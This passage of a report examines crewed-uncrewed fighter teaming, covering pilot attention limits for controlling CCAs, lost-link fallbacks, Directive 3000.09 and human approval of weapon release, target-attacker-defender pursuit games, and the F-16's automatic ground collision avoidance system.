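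That threshold allows a rough estimate for a fighter pilot. Suppose that flying the fighter and using its own systems takes up 50% of the pilot's time, which leaves 20% for CCAs. Suppose also that each CCA needs ten seconds of attention every two minutes:

0.20 × 120 seconds = 24 seconds available

24 ÷ 10 = 2.4 aircraft

So the pilot could manage two CCAs. Penney cites industry studies that suggest six or seven per piloted aircraft. With six, the pilot could give each one only four seconds every two minutes, which might be enough to glance at its status but hardly enough to judge a request to fire.

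These inputs are guesses, and the study's participants sat at a desk and did not have to fly. An average also doesn't show the worst moments, such as when enemy aircraft appear and several CCAs may need an answer at the same time, just as the pilot has to defend the fighter.

Better software can lower the demand on pilots. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, said that pilots at first wanted every bit of information and control over every detail, but cared less about the details as they became more comfortable. Their comfort alone doesn't show whether they had learned which details were unnecessary or had come to trust the software too much.

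### When the link drops or the pilot turns without warning

The Air Force does not appear to have published what a CCA does when it loses its link. The FAA's definition of lost link involves a predictable or planned manoeuvre, which suits airspace shared with airliners. But in combat, a CCA that always flies to the same point is easy to ambush and leaves its partner without protection. Penney argues that, in the worst case, CCAs must be able to continue their missions without communications.

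The best fallback state probably depends on the task. A decoy can continue without a link because it only has to be seen. A scout that cannot report is nearly useless for scouting, so it might as well return or act as a decoy. The choice is harder for a jammer, which may keep protecting the pilot or may interfere with friendly radios and radars after the plan has changed. An armed CCA could keep flying with its weapons locked. These choices all have to be made before take-off, and the pilot has to remember them.

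The satellite link from the May 2026 test could reduce the problem by giving the pilot a second route to the CCA, but an enemy can attack either route. If all communication is lost, the official statement that a human operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times" cannot be literally true unless orders given in advance count as command.

Even with a working link, the CCA may have no information about its pilot's next manoeuvre. At 250 metres per second, a pilot pulling 5 g turns through 90 degrees in about eight seconds. In that time, a CCA that holds its course flies another two kilometres, and if it was scouting ahead of the fighter, it is now off to one side.

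Human wingmen face the same problem and handle it by watching the leader, listening to the radio and knowing from the briefing what the leader is likely to do. Penney recommends using crewed formations as a model for CCA software, and expects the machine to defer to the human as a wingman does to a leader. No published test shows what happens when a pilot breaks away without telling the CCA.

Most of the published work on shared understanding concerns information sent from the uncrewed aircraft to the pilot. The Eglin team recommended ways of showing pilots the uncrewed aircraft's planned and current actions. In the F-35 test, the MQ-20 sent the fighter data on the positions of other aircraft. A fighter could likewise send its control inputs automatically, as the vehicle leading the German protection truck does on slip roads, but those inputs wouldn't show why the pilot was turning. A pilot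 evading a missile wants the CCA to help or stay clear, while one heading home short of fuel wants it to follow or cover the retreat.

One partial solution is a single "defending" button within reach of a hand already on the controls. The pilot could use it to signal the most urgent part of their intent to the CCA without looking at a screen.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose latest published text appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that a weapon's commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force. Operators must receive clear information on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the limits its operators intended, it must stop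 or request further input, and without a communications link it can only stop.

The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that US diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level of judgement varies with the setting. That is a fair point about weapons as different as a ship's gun and a loitering drone, but it gives the designer of a cockpit display little guidance.

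Borger told the conference that the directive requires humans to remain in control of lethal decisions, but its text permits autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Most of these weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, do not need this approval as long as they have no autonomous mode.

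The CCA programme has a stricter rule. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, only a human operator may decide to release a weapon from these jets. This rule governs how the aircraft are used, so the Air Force could change it without changing the airframe. *Just Security* describes a similar case, Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself but whose users have a human make the final decision.

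The directive exempts an autonomous weapon from senior review if an operator supervises it and it defends a vehicle with people aboard against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The weapon may attack only "materiel" targets, which would clearly include a missile. The exemption covers "networked defense", so the weapon could be on a separate shield vehicle instead of the vehicle it protects.

A CCA that shot down missiles aimed at its pilot would seem to qualify. The programme's rule would still require a human decision for each weapon release, and the delay could do the most harm in this case. A missile travelling at 1,000 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in 20 seconds. If the pilot takes ten seconds to notice, understand and approve a request, the CCA loses half the time it had. There is a good case for letting software fire at incoming missiles while keeping human approval for attacks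 on aircraft, provided that the software can reliably tell the two apart. Patriot systems failed to do so in 2003, when they misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles and shot them down.

### Whether approval is a real decision

The official view is that the software speeds up the work and people still make the decision. McMullen said his team required its software agents, including those trained by deep reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), to ask permission before every simulated shot.

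Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟*, a November 2026 article on a US-Chinese understanding about military AI, sets out the main objection. A human's approval can become a formality if software gathers the information, picks the target and chooses the moment. The human needs enough time and independent information to review the recommendation, and must be able to refuse it. People also tend to trust automated advice even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias.

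For a pilot commanding a CCA, a lack of independent information may be a bigger problem than a lack of time. When the target is within range of the fighter's own radar, the pilot can compare the radar data with the CCA's. But a CCA is sent ahead as a scout to detect what the fighter cannot. Flying it further ahead protects the pilot better but also makes the pilot more reliant on its data. Another aircraft, such as an E-7A, could provide data to check it against.

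The July 2026 live-fire announcement could also describe different kinds of approval. The Air Force reserved the release decision for a human, yet General Dale White, who manages major weapons programmes, said that a CCA could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The pilot might decide to attack one identified aircraft and leave only the launch to the software. The parameters might instead be an area and a type of target, in which case the pilot makes a much broader decision earlier and the software chooses what to hit.

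The directive's term "specific target group" does not settle how far a commander's approval extends. *Just Security* gives the example of a commander who approves an attack on a particular tank formation, which then scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the individual tanks. Aircraft scatter in seconds, so a CCA could face the same problem on almost every mission.

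The Air Force could measure whether pilots exercise judgement. Testers could mix false requests, such as a request to attack a friendly aircraft, into a simulator session and count how many the pilots reject as they become busier. The published accounts of the flight tests do not report whether pilots refused any requests.

### Changing the rules

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline fell on 3 September 2026, but no updated text appears to be public.

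In a letter to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty update which weakened safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might trigger such incidents by manipulating the weapons. The memorandum does call for reliable and controllable systems, so faster adoption need not mean weaker testing. Still, ninety days is a short time to rewrite rules for technology tested mostly in simulated combat.

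Congress may define human judgement more precisely. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and records of how the system selected its targets. Those records would help with the debriefings McMullen wants, in which pilots could learn why an uncrewed aircraft acted as it did.

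The bill would also require fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. If that means steering by hand, Anduril might have to add the stick and throttle it deliberately left out of its CCA, and a fighter pilot would have no time to use them. If an order to break off and return home is enough, the existing approach may already comply.

Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing dated 17 November, reports that the House had passed its own version but the full Senate had not taken up its committee's bill. Liang describes the House committee's text as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon. Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress agrees on a final version first.

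## The geometry of defending a piloted aircraft from a pursuer

Mathematicians have studied an abstract version of how an uncrewed jet could defend the fighter that commands it for decades, but no published flight test shows one doing so. In the target-attacker-defender game, an attacker chases a target (the crewed aircraft) while a defender (the shield vehicle) tries to reach the attacker before it catches the target. In most papers, though, the defender is a missile launched by the aircraft or its wingman.

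The problem is a differential game, in which players move continuously and can change course at any moment. Rufus Isaacs introduced the theory of such games in 1951, according to Anderson's (2018) master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Defender-assisted Evasion and Pursuit Maneuvers*.

### Three points in a plane

*The Complete Differential Game of Active Target Defense* (Garcia, Casbeer and Pachter, 2020) sets out the standard rules. The target, attacker and defender are points that move at constant speed in two dimensions and can turn instantly. The attacker wins if it reaches the target, and the target and defender win if the defender reaches the attacker first. The attacker and defender are equally fast. The target is slower, since a faster target could outrun the attacker without a defender.

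All three players know everyone's current position and speed, but not which way an opponent will turn next. Real aircraft take seconds to turn, so the model fits best when the players are far apart.

The rules determine who wins, but the players also need a score to tell a narrow result from a comfortable one. If the pair can win, the score is the distance between target and attacker at interception, which the pair tries to maximize and the attacker tries to minimize. If the attacker can win, the score is the distance between defender and target at capture, which the pair tries to minimize so that the defender is close enough to take advantage if the attacker makes a mistake.

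Garcia and colleagues treat the headings of the target and the defender as one joint decision, which is mathematically reasonable because the two have the same goal. This leaves two sides with opposite interests, and such a game can have a definite value, a score that each side can secure whatever the other does. If the target and defender chose their headings separately, each one's best heading would depend on what it expected the other to do.

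With real aircraft, this assumption means that either one program steers both aircraft or the pilot turns to the calculated heading as soon as it changes. In the American tests, by contrast, the pilot flies the fighter freely and occasionally sends the uncrewed jet a broad order.

### A game the pilot can lose by instinct

Suppose the attacker is at (4, 0), the defender at (−4, 0) and the target at (2, 3). The line midway between attacker and defender is the vertical axis, x = 0. As *Escape Regions of the Active Target Defense Differential Game* (2015) explains, the attacker and defender can each reach any point on their own side of this line before the other can. The target starts on the attacker's side, so it has to cross the line before the attacker catches it.

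If the target flies straight to some point on the midline, it succeeds as long as it gets there before the attacker could. The speed it needs, as a fraction of the attacker's speed, is its own distance to the crossing point divided by the attacker's distance to the same point:

| Target's heading | Crossing point | Target's distance | Attacker's distance | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | (0, 3.53) | 2.07 | 5.34 | 0.39 |
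| Level, towards the defender's side | (0, 3) | 2.00 | 5.00 | 0.40 |
| Straight at the defender | (0, 2) | 2.24 | 4.47 | 0.50 |
| Straight away from the attacker | (0, 6) | 3.61 | 7.21 | 0.50 |

The target's best heading is about 15 degrees off level, angled away from the attacker. Compared with level flight, this lengthens the target's trip slightly and the attacker's trip by more.

There is also a short formula for the lowest speed that works, which Anderson gives for this equal-speed game. Take the target's distance from the defender, subtract its distance from the attacker, and divide by the distance between attacker and defender:

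(6.71 − 3.61) ÷ 8 = 0.39

If the target is nearer to the defender than to the attacker, the result is negative. The target is then already on the safe side of the midline and would survive even if it stood still.

Now suppose the pilot can fly at 0.45 times the attacker's speed, and define one time unit as the time the attacker takes to travel one distance unit. If the pilot flies level, the aircraft crosses the midline after 4.4 time units, while the attacker would need 5 to reach the same point. If the pilot flees directly away from the attacker, the aircraft survives longer, about 6.6 time units, but the attacker catches it 0.36 distance units short of the midline. The defender could reach that point only about 0.4 time units after the capture.

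A lone pilot should flee directly away from the pursuer, because this postpones capture for as long as possible. With a defender nearby, the same reaction loses a game that the pair could have won. Running straight to the defender is no better in this example, since it also needs a speed of 0.50, so the pilot has to resist both instincts and fly a different course.

Anderson also points out that when the attacker should win, a target that runs from the attacker without moving towards the defender may lose the chance to use a later mistake by the attacker to escape.

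### How much the defender has to know about the pilot

In this example, the defender can simply mirror the attacker, as Anderson describes. When the attacker moves up, the defender moves up by the same amount, and when the attacker moves left, the defender moves right by the same amount. The two are then always at the same height and the same distance from the midline, so if the attacker reaches the line, the defender reaches the same point at the same moment.

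A mirroring defender needs to see only the attacker. It does not need to know what the pilot intends, because the pilot is safe after crossing the midline by any route. But the pilot must know where the midline is, so a simple heading to fly may be the most useful thing the uncrewed aircraft could send to the cockpit.

Mirroring is safe but wasteful. In one of Anderson's simulations, the attacker kept pointing at the target's current position, and a mirroring defender intercepted the attacker 0.064 units from the target. A defender that knew the target's heading and flew straight to the interception point stopped the attacker 0.120 units away, nearly twice as far. That defender also knew how the attacker would steer, so the improvement can't be attributed to knowing the pilot's intent alone.

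A delay makes that intent more important. If the defender always reacts half a second late to an attacker moving at 1,000 metres per second, it can be up to 500 metres from its proper mirror position when the attacker reaches the midline. In the standard game, interception means exact contact, so any gap lets the attacker get past. A real defender can act at some distance, known as its capture radius, so the delay matters once the gap exceeds that radius.

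To close the gap, the defender has to move before it sees the attacker move, so it must predict the attacker's course, which depends on where the pilot is going. In the worked example, the defender's heading to the four crossing points ranges from 27 to 56 degrees above the horizontal. A defender that reacts instantly can learn which point matters by watching the attacker, but one that has to commit early needs the pilot to tell it.

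A defender that starts late but then reacts instantly causes a milder problem. It can still mirror the attacker, but across a new midline that is further from the target. If the defender in the example starts one time unit late, the target needs a speed of about 0.48 to escape in level flight, or 0.46 on the best heading. The pilot who could have escaped at 0.45 no longer can, and would not realise this without knowing about the delay.

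Lower speed has a similar effect. At 80% of the attacker's speed, the defender covers four units while the attacker flies the five units to the level crossing point, so the defender is still one unit short. Garcia and colleagues note that a faster attacker can always go around a slower defender if interception requires exact contact. A slower defender therefore needs a large enough capture radius and must be in roughly the right place early. Both the place and the time depend on the pilot's route.

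The pilot can make up for some of the defender's weakness. *Optimal cooperative pursuit and evasion strategies against a homing missile* (2011) shows that a target can lure an attacker into a position where a less manoeuvrable defender can still intercept it. This result assumes perfect information and that the pair already knows how the attacker steers. The strategy is also demanding for the pilot, who must act as bait and trust the defender to be in place.

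A faster defender reduces these demands. *Active Target Defense Differential Game with a Fast Defender* (Garcia, Casbeer and Pachter, 2015) extends the formula to this case. If the defender in the example is 25% faster than the attacker, the speed the target needs falls from 0.39 to about 0.28. If the defender is about 1.9 times as fast as the attacker, it can reach the target first, and the pilot would not have to move. A faster defender can therefore partly replace good coordination with the pilot.

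### An attacker that is also prey

The attacker chases the target while the defender chases the attacker. According to *Dynamic network analysis of a target defense differential game with limited observations* (2021), these two simultaneous chases make the game much more complex than an ordinary pursuit. The attacker cannot simply take the shortest route to the target, because that route may lead it to the defender.

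In one simulation in the 2020 paper, Garcia and colleagues test an attacker that ignores this. The attacker is twice as fast as the target and starts from a winning position, but it always steers straight at the target's current location. The target and defender do not know that it will steer this way and only recalculate their headings from the current positions. The defender still intercepts the attacker before it reaches the target. The attacker could have won by flying to a point further from the defender.

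Garcia and colleagues present this as a refutation of an earlier paper that had recommended direct pursuit. Anderson's thesis shows that in part of the attacker's winning region, direct pursuit succeeds whatever the pair does, and takes the least time. In the rest of the region, the pair can win if the attacker uses direct pursuit. In one of Anderson's examples, the attacker is directly between the target and the defender, with an apparently clear path to the target. The target moves off the line and towards the defender, and the attacker loses if it persists with direct pursuit.

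*Analysis of Role Switch for Cooperative Target Defense Differential Game* (2021) examines a faster attacker that tries to capture the target and survive. The paper divides the attacker's behaviour into three stages, each with its own strategy, and derives the conditions for switching between them. The attacker can therefore switch between pursuing and evading during a single engagement as the positions change.

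The best strategy for the target and defender depends on the capture radii of the attacker and defender. If the attacker's is larger, the target and defender cooperate to avoid or at least delay capture. If the defender's is larger, the target can try to meet the defender and shelter beside it, which ends the engagement. The paper calculates the starting positions from which the target can reach the defender in time. Such a meeting gives no advantage when speeds are equal and capture requires exact contact. Anderson found that the target can then reach the defender's protection only from positions where it could already escape by crossing the midline.

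In the fast-defender game, the boundary is a circle around the attacker's side instead of a straight midline. If the target starts inside the circle, it chooses where to cross, and the attacker's best reply is to head for the same point. If the target starts outside, the attacker chooses where the defender will intercept it, and the target flees directly away from that point.

A pilot who crosses the boundary should therefore switch from flying towards a chosen point to flying away from one. The boundary is invisible and moves whenever the attacker and defender move relative to each other, so the pilot would need a display that shows it.

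### The unknown is usually the enemy

Many papers relax the assumption that every player has complete information, but the missing information is mostly about the attacker. *Defender-Attacker-Target Game* (2018) reports that earlier work assumed either that the attacker knew the defender's and target's controls or that they knew the attacker's. It therefore models the contest separately from each side's point of view. *Multi-Attacker Single-Defender Target Defense in Conical Environments* (2025) gives the players a limited sensing range, so they may lose sight of their opponents.

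In *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Framework For Cooperative Three-Agent Target Defense Game* (Manoharan and Sujit, 2022), the target and defender have to estimate the attacker's position and heading from noisy measurements, while the attacker sees both of them accurately. The attacker also changes its method of steering every second without their knowledge. Allowing for the largest likely error in the estimates makes the region from which the target can escape somewhat smaller.

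Even so, one program calculates the movements of both the target and the defender, so the defender always knows what its partner will do, though it can be wrong about where the attacker is. An uncrewed jet defending a fighter could be wrong about what the pilot will do just as often as it is wrong about the attacker's position.

The two kinds of uncertainty also have very different consequences. If the pair has accurate positions and plays its best strategy, it can guarantee the value of the game against any attacker, and an attacker that chooses an unexpected course can only improve the pair's result. In an example in the 2015 paper by Garcia and colleagues, the target would be 5.37 units from the attacker at interception if everyone played perfectly. The distance rose to 5.61 when the attacker used a different method, unknown to the pair.

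An attacker's error helps the defence, but the guarantee does not hold if the pilot flies unexpectedly, because the pilot's heading is part of the strategy that provides it. In the worked example, at a speed of 0.45 and against the best attacker, perfect play leaves the target 0.33 units clear at interception. Flying level reduces this margin to 0.25, and fleeing directly from the attacker leads to capture.

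Anderson's thesis gives a rough idea of how much farther from the attacker the defender ends up when the partners' choices don't match. In a position where the attacker should win, the defender finished 0.153 units from the attacker when all three players headed for the same point. When only the defender chose another point, the distance was 0.236 to 0.349 units. The alternative points were geometrical candidates, not realistic guesses about a pilot, so the results show only that the partners' choices have to fit together.

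A few papers examine how much the partners tell each other. Garcia and colleagues summarise work by Prokopov and Shima that compares three arrangements. In the first, the defender acts independently and the target knows what it will do. In the second, the target acts independently and the defender knows what it will do. The third, in which both continuously exchange their positions and control commands, works best. The comparison assumes that the attacker is unaware of the defender and steers in a known way.

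The second arrangement is close to a pilot who flies freely while an uncrewed jet adapts, but the defender knows the target's future behaviour, which a pilot in trouble may not have decided yet. The survey *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (2020) also lists work by Rubinsky and Gutman on a target and defender that do not cooperate. Rubinsky and Gutman look for ways the attacker can evade the defender and continue the chase, so their work does not show how a defender can cope with an unpredictable pilot.

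Two papers from 2026 are useful extensions of earlier work, but neither addresses a target whose pilot might turn the wrong way. *Flyby Distance Pursuit for Guarding a Target with an Inferior Guard* (2026) studies a guard that is weaker than the attacker. *Distributed Attacker Assignment and Interception Control in Multi-Agent Target-Attacker-Defender Games* (2026) divides the area around a target among several defenders, so that when an attacker leaves one defender's sector, the next defender takes over.

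A modest next step would be to keep the equal-speed game and give the pilot a short list of plausible reactions, such as flying level, fleeing or turning towards the defender. The defender would choose the movement that worked best across the list. The answer is already known for a defender that reacts instantly, since mirroring works for any pilot who gets across the line. Slow and late defenders are more interesting because they have to guess the pilot's reaction before seeing it.

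### Primary, escort and decoy

A shield vehicle can also protect its partner without intercepting anything. In *Collaborative Threat-Aware Autonomy (CTAA)*, Sharma, Sinha and Weintraub (2026) simulate three uncrewed vehicles crossing a corridor that two hostile pursuers patrol. The "primary", which is the most valuable, flies along the centre, while an "escort" and a "decoy" fly parallel routes 0.9 units to either side. Each steers away from danger without communicating with the others.

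In the main run, a vehicle flying alone is captured if it flies straight through but arrives if it steers around the danger. When all three vehicles fly together, a pursuer captures the escort and the other two arrive. The primary's highest momentary risk, on the study's 0-to-1 scale, falls from 0.68 alone to 0.52 with the team. The escort does not try to stop the pursuers, so despite its name it works as a second decoy.

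The study's headline figure is a rise in the probability of success from 0.72 for one vehicle to 0.978 for three. This comes from a standard formula for independent attempts. If each vehicle arrives with probability p, the probability that at least one of three arrives is:

1 − (1 − p)³

With p = 0.72, the formula gives 0.978. But in 100 simulations with random variations in the pursuers, the single vehicle arrived only 66 times, and with p = 0.66 the formula gives 0.961. The study reports 0.978 for both rates in different places, though elsewhere it correctly gives 0.96 for the lower one. It also describes the increase from 0.72 to 0.978 as 35.8 percentage points, but the increase is 25.8 points, or 35.8% in relative terms.

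A more serious problem is that the study's reported safety margins contradict its own definition. It defines the margin as a risk limit of 0.35 minus the highest risk that any vehicle faces, so the margin can never exceed 0.35, but it reports 0.48 for the team. For the single vehicle, whose risk peaked at 0.68, the margin should be −0.33, but the study reports +0.33. Its claim that the vehicles stayed within a safe margin therefore does not hold.

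At least one of the three vehicles arrived in all 100 team simulations. This is a good result, but the reported uncertainty of zero is misleading, because a true success rate of 97% could still produce 100 successes in a row. The formula assumes that the vehicles succeed or fail independently, but they face the same two pursuers, so a pursuer with an unusually long range endangers all three at once. Conversely, a pursuer chasing the escort cannot chase the primary, which would make the team do better than the formula predicts.

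For all of these rates, a mission is successful if at least one vehicle arrives. This is the wrong measure when one vehicle carries people, though it can be sensible when all three are uncrewed and any of them can do the job. If each vehicle independently had a 66% chance of arriving, the primary would be lost in 34 missions out of 100. About 30 of those would still count as successes because the escort or the decoy would arrive.

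The most important measure for a crewed primary is how often the primary itself arrives, compared with how often it would arrive alone. Sharma and colleagues do not report this for the 100 team simulations. The lower peak risk in the main run suggests that the primary benefits, but one run is not enough to show by how much.

Another experiment, in which each pursuer chases the nearest vehicle, looks more favourable. The pursuers capture the escort after 1.7 seconds and the decoy after 2.45 seconds, and the primary crosses safely. This is the protection a pilot would want, and the vehicles achieve it without exchanging messages.

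However, this result depends heavily on the set-up. The three vehicles start side by side with the primary in the middle, so any pursuer within 0.45 units of the centre line would be nearest to the primary and would chase it first. Each pursuer stops after one capture. At the second capture, the primary still has about three quarters of the corridor ahead of it, and the pursuers are twice as fast. The result may apply to missiles, which attack once, but an armed aircraft could turn and attack again. A third pursuer could also capture the primary even if each attacked only once.

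The vehicles need no information about each other because they keep to separate routes that the designers chose in advance. But if a human pilot swerved into the escort's route, the piloted aircraft could become the nearest target, and the escort would have no way to detect that it should move.

Sharma and colleagues plan to let the vehicles change roles during a mission, so that a surviving escort could become the new primary if the first one is lost. This is a sensible way to save the mission when all three vehicles are uncrewed. If the primary carries a crew, the escort could still take over the task, but the crew it was meant to protect would already be lost.

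## Automatic ground collision avoidance, which takes the controls from the pilot

In automatic ground collision avoidance, software aboard the pilot's own aircraft takes the controls from the pilot, flies one manoeuvre and gives them back. This report includes the system because it is a well-documented reversal of control authority in regular service.

Automatic ground collision avoidance is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented or have passed out in a hard turn. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a summary from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes.

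Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, trace the F-16 system's history back to 1984. They report that a defence safety council found in 2005–06 that the crash rate had not changed despite numerous ground warning systems. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly.

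### How the takeover works

The F-16's system, called Auto GCAS, repeats the same steps throughout the flight:

1. The navigation system places the aircraft on a digital terrain map.
2. Software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now.
3. It draws a profile of the terrain ahead from the map.
4. It compares the path with the profile, adding a buffer for errors.
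5. If the two touch, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, put this kind of test in a general form. Let A be the set of states in which the aircraft is clear of the ground, and let φ(t; x) be its state t seconds after a recovery begins from state x. The aircraft is safe now if

φ(t; x) ∈ A for every t ≥ 0

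An aircraft can therefore be well above the ground and already unsafe, because it is diving too steeply for the pull-up to work.

Control of a fighter has to pass between the pilot and the system in flight, whereas the German protection truck changes mode at a standstill. Once a recovery starts, the system flies the aircraft until it will clear the terrain, then returns control to the pilot. If the pilot is still unconscious, the aircraft is at least no longer heading for the ground, and a new dive should trigger a new recovery because the system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain.

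### Why avoiding the crash comes last

The designers ranked three rules: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. It seems odd to put avoiding collisions last, since that is the system's purpose.

The first rule forbids a recovery during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause a collision. It also forbids one when a supporting subsystem has failed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a navigation fault that makes the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. The fallback is therefore to do nothing, which is acceptable only because a capable person is normally flying.

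Under the second rule, the system must stay inactive during landings, because landing requires flying towards the ground. The pilot can also choose between a "norm" mode and a "min" mode. The "min" mode has smaller buffers to allow low flying, so it gives less protection.

The reason for this ranking is that pilots can switch the system off. The FAA VAIL Project explains that they will do so if it keeps interfering, and then it protects nobody. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot said a single false "fly-up" would probably be enough.

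### Waiting until intent hardly matters

The pilot of a diving F-16 may be about to fire at a ground target or may be unconscious, and the two dives can look identical for several seconds. Auto GCAS takes control only when hardly any pilot would still be flying that path on purpose. It does not try to determine whether the pilot is conscious.

Engineers located this point with flight tests in the 1990s. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. They then rated the timing and their anxiety. The tests measured the time left before even a maximum-performance recovery would scrape the ground, whereas earlier work had measured height. Pilots did not regard a recovery as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left.

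The recovery also has to be aggressive, because a gentle pull-up would have to start earlier. Niedober and colleagues describe the 1.5 seconds as a budget that must cover every error in the map, the sensors and the predicted path. A less accurate map needs a larger buffer, which uses more of the budget.

An illustrative example shows the trade-off. The numbers are invented, not taken from the F-16. An aircraft dives at 30 degrees with its wings level at 250 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres of height each second. If the pull-up bends its path at 40 m/s², the curve has a radius of 250² ÷ 40, or about 1,560 metres. Before levelling off, the aircraft loses

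1,560 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 210 metres

So 210 metres is the last possible height for a recovery, and a takeover with 1.5 seconds left begins at about 400 metres.

Suppose that alert pilots in such dives pull up with 4 seconds left on average, with a standard deviation of 1 second. Suppose also that the software's height prediction has a standard deviation of 60 metres, and that both quantities follow a normal distribution:

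| Time left at takeover | Height margin | False takeovers per 1,000 deliberate dives | Crashes per 1,000 real emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 375 m | 159 | about 0 |
| 1.5 s | 188 m | 6 | 1 |
| 0.5 s | 63 m | 0.2 | 149 |

Waiting until 1.5 seconds removes 96% of the false takeovers but causes one crash per 1,000 emergencies. Waiting one second longer removes the remaining six or so false takeovers but causes 148 more crashes.

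The 3-second setting looks safest only if every pilot leaves the system on. Its advantage would disappear if one pilot in 1,000 switched the system off in annoyance, and far more than that would do so with 159 false takeovers per 1,000 dives.

### The student pilot who passed out

On 5 May 2016, a student pilot from an allied country passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another jet, called "two recover" three times. At about the third call, the collision avoidance software took over. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, reports that this happened at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. Hobbs and colleagues write that the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

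In Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student recalls waking to the instructor's voice, being confused for one second, then seeing the ground coming and pulling up. The automatic recovery had already begun by then. At 652 knots, an aircraft travels about 1,100 feet in one second.

Calling an event a "save" involves some judgement, since nobody can be certain what the pilot would have managed alone, but the judgement seems sound in this case.

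### The record since 2014

In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). AFRL's summary gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts include one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one jet carried two people. Futurism reports two of the rescues, both of pilots who had passed out over Nevada in 2020, at 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground.

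Before the system entered service, Edwards AFB, which tested it, published a projection that it would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining life. By the latest count, it has already saved more than 10 people and close to 14 aircraft, but that count may include other countries' jets, while the projection covered only the US Air Force.

The development tests were also encouraging. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. By the usual statistical rule, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 560. It also covers only whether the recovery works once it starts, not how often it starts unnecessarily.

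Some crashes happened before the system reached the aircraft, or in situations it does not cover. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes two F-16 pilots who died in late 2014, shortly after the retrofit began. One became disoriented and crashed into the Gulf of Mexico. The other hit the ground on a landing approach in the Middle East. A working system might not have prevented the second crash, because it is meant to stay inactive during landings.

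AFRL states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes into terrain. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe this figure as the share of historical incidents that the design should prevent. It is therefore an estimate from past crashes, not a success rate measured in service, and it applies only if the pilot has left the system on.

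### Pilots' resistance and what changed it

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), an air-safety presentation, describes "fierce resistance from the pilot community" to the system. For *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots to find the reasons. They encountered the saying that controlled flight into terrain "weeds out the weak", and the belief among some decision makers that good pilots don't crash. Several pilots thought the system would help their colleagues but that they would not need it themselves. There was also a rumour that the system had failed on an aircraft that crashed, but that aircraft did not have it.

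The change was partly institutional. In 2003 the US defence secretary ordered the services to halve their accidents, and the safety council's study concluded that fighters could reach this goal only with automatic recovery. Combat systems often took funding priority over safety systems, so supporters presented Auto GCAS as both.

Lyons and colleagues found that the test pilots came to accept the system mainly because it raised no false alarms. The pilots also liked the manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a hard pull, because they had been trained to do the same. Seeing the system work in flight helped too. Of the pilots, 65% were comfortable with a level of automation at which the computer does the whole job and then reports to the human what it did.

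All of these pilots had flown the system during its development, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the results too positive. A writer for Fighter Sweep interviewed current and former F-16 pilots after the system entered service and had not met one who disliked it. This evidence is informal, but it comes from people who had to fly with the system.

Pilots could also trust the system too much. Three of the 15 test pilots said having it would change how they flew, and one had already felt more comfortable flying lower because of it.

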